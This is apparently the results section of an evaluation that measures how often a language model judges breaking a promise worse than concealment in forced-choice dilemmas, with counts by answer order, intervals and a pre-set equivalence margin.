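| Breaking the promise is worse | 862 | 713 |
| Concealment is worse | 628 | 779 |
| Refusals | 7 | 5 |
| Unreadable replies | 3 | 3 |
| Share for the promise, usable answers | 57.9% | 47.8% |

The estimate is the average of the two shares in the last row. Reporting only one order would have suggested a preference of almost 8 points for one answer or 2 points for the other, depending on the order. Keeping only pairs of answers that agreed would have raised the estimate to about 55.5%, outside the margin.

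| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | One model version, temperature 1, reasoning off, forced choice, one question form, no deployment context |
| Exclusions | 18 of 3,000 replies (0.6%); the software dropped no ties or contradictory answers |
| Estimate | 52.8% judge breaking the promise worse |
| 95% interval | 50.7% to 54.9% |
| 90% interval, for equivalence | 51.1% to 54.6% |
| Unit of resampling | The dilemma, with all ten of its answers |
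| Bounds for missing answers | Estimate between 52.5% and 53.1%; 95% interval widens to 50.4% to 55.2%, 90% interval to 50.8% to 54.8% |
| Margin, fixed in advance | ±5 points, because the planned product would handle 1,000 such cases a month and its operator accepts a gap of 100 between the two verdicts |
| Conclusion | In dilemmas of this kind, asked in this form, the model judges breaking the promise worse slightly more often than concealment, by less than the margin. |
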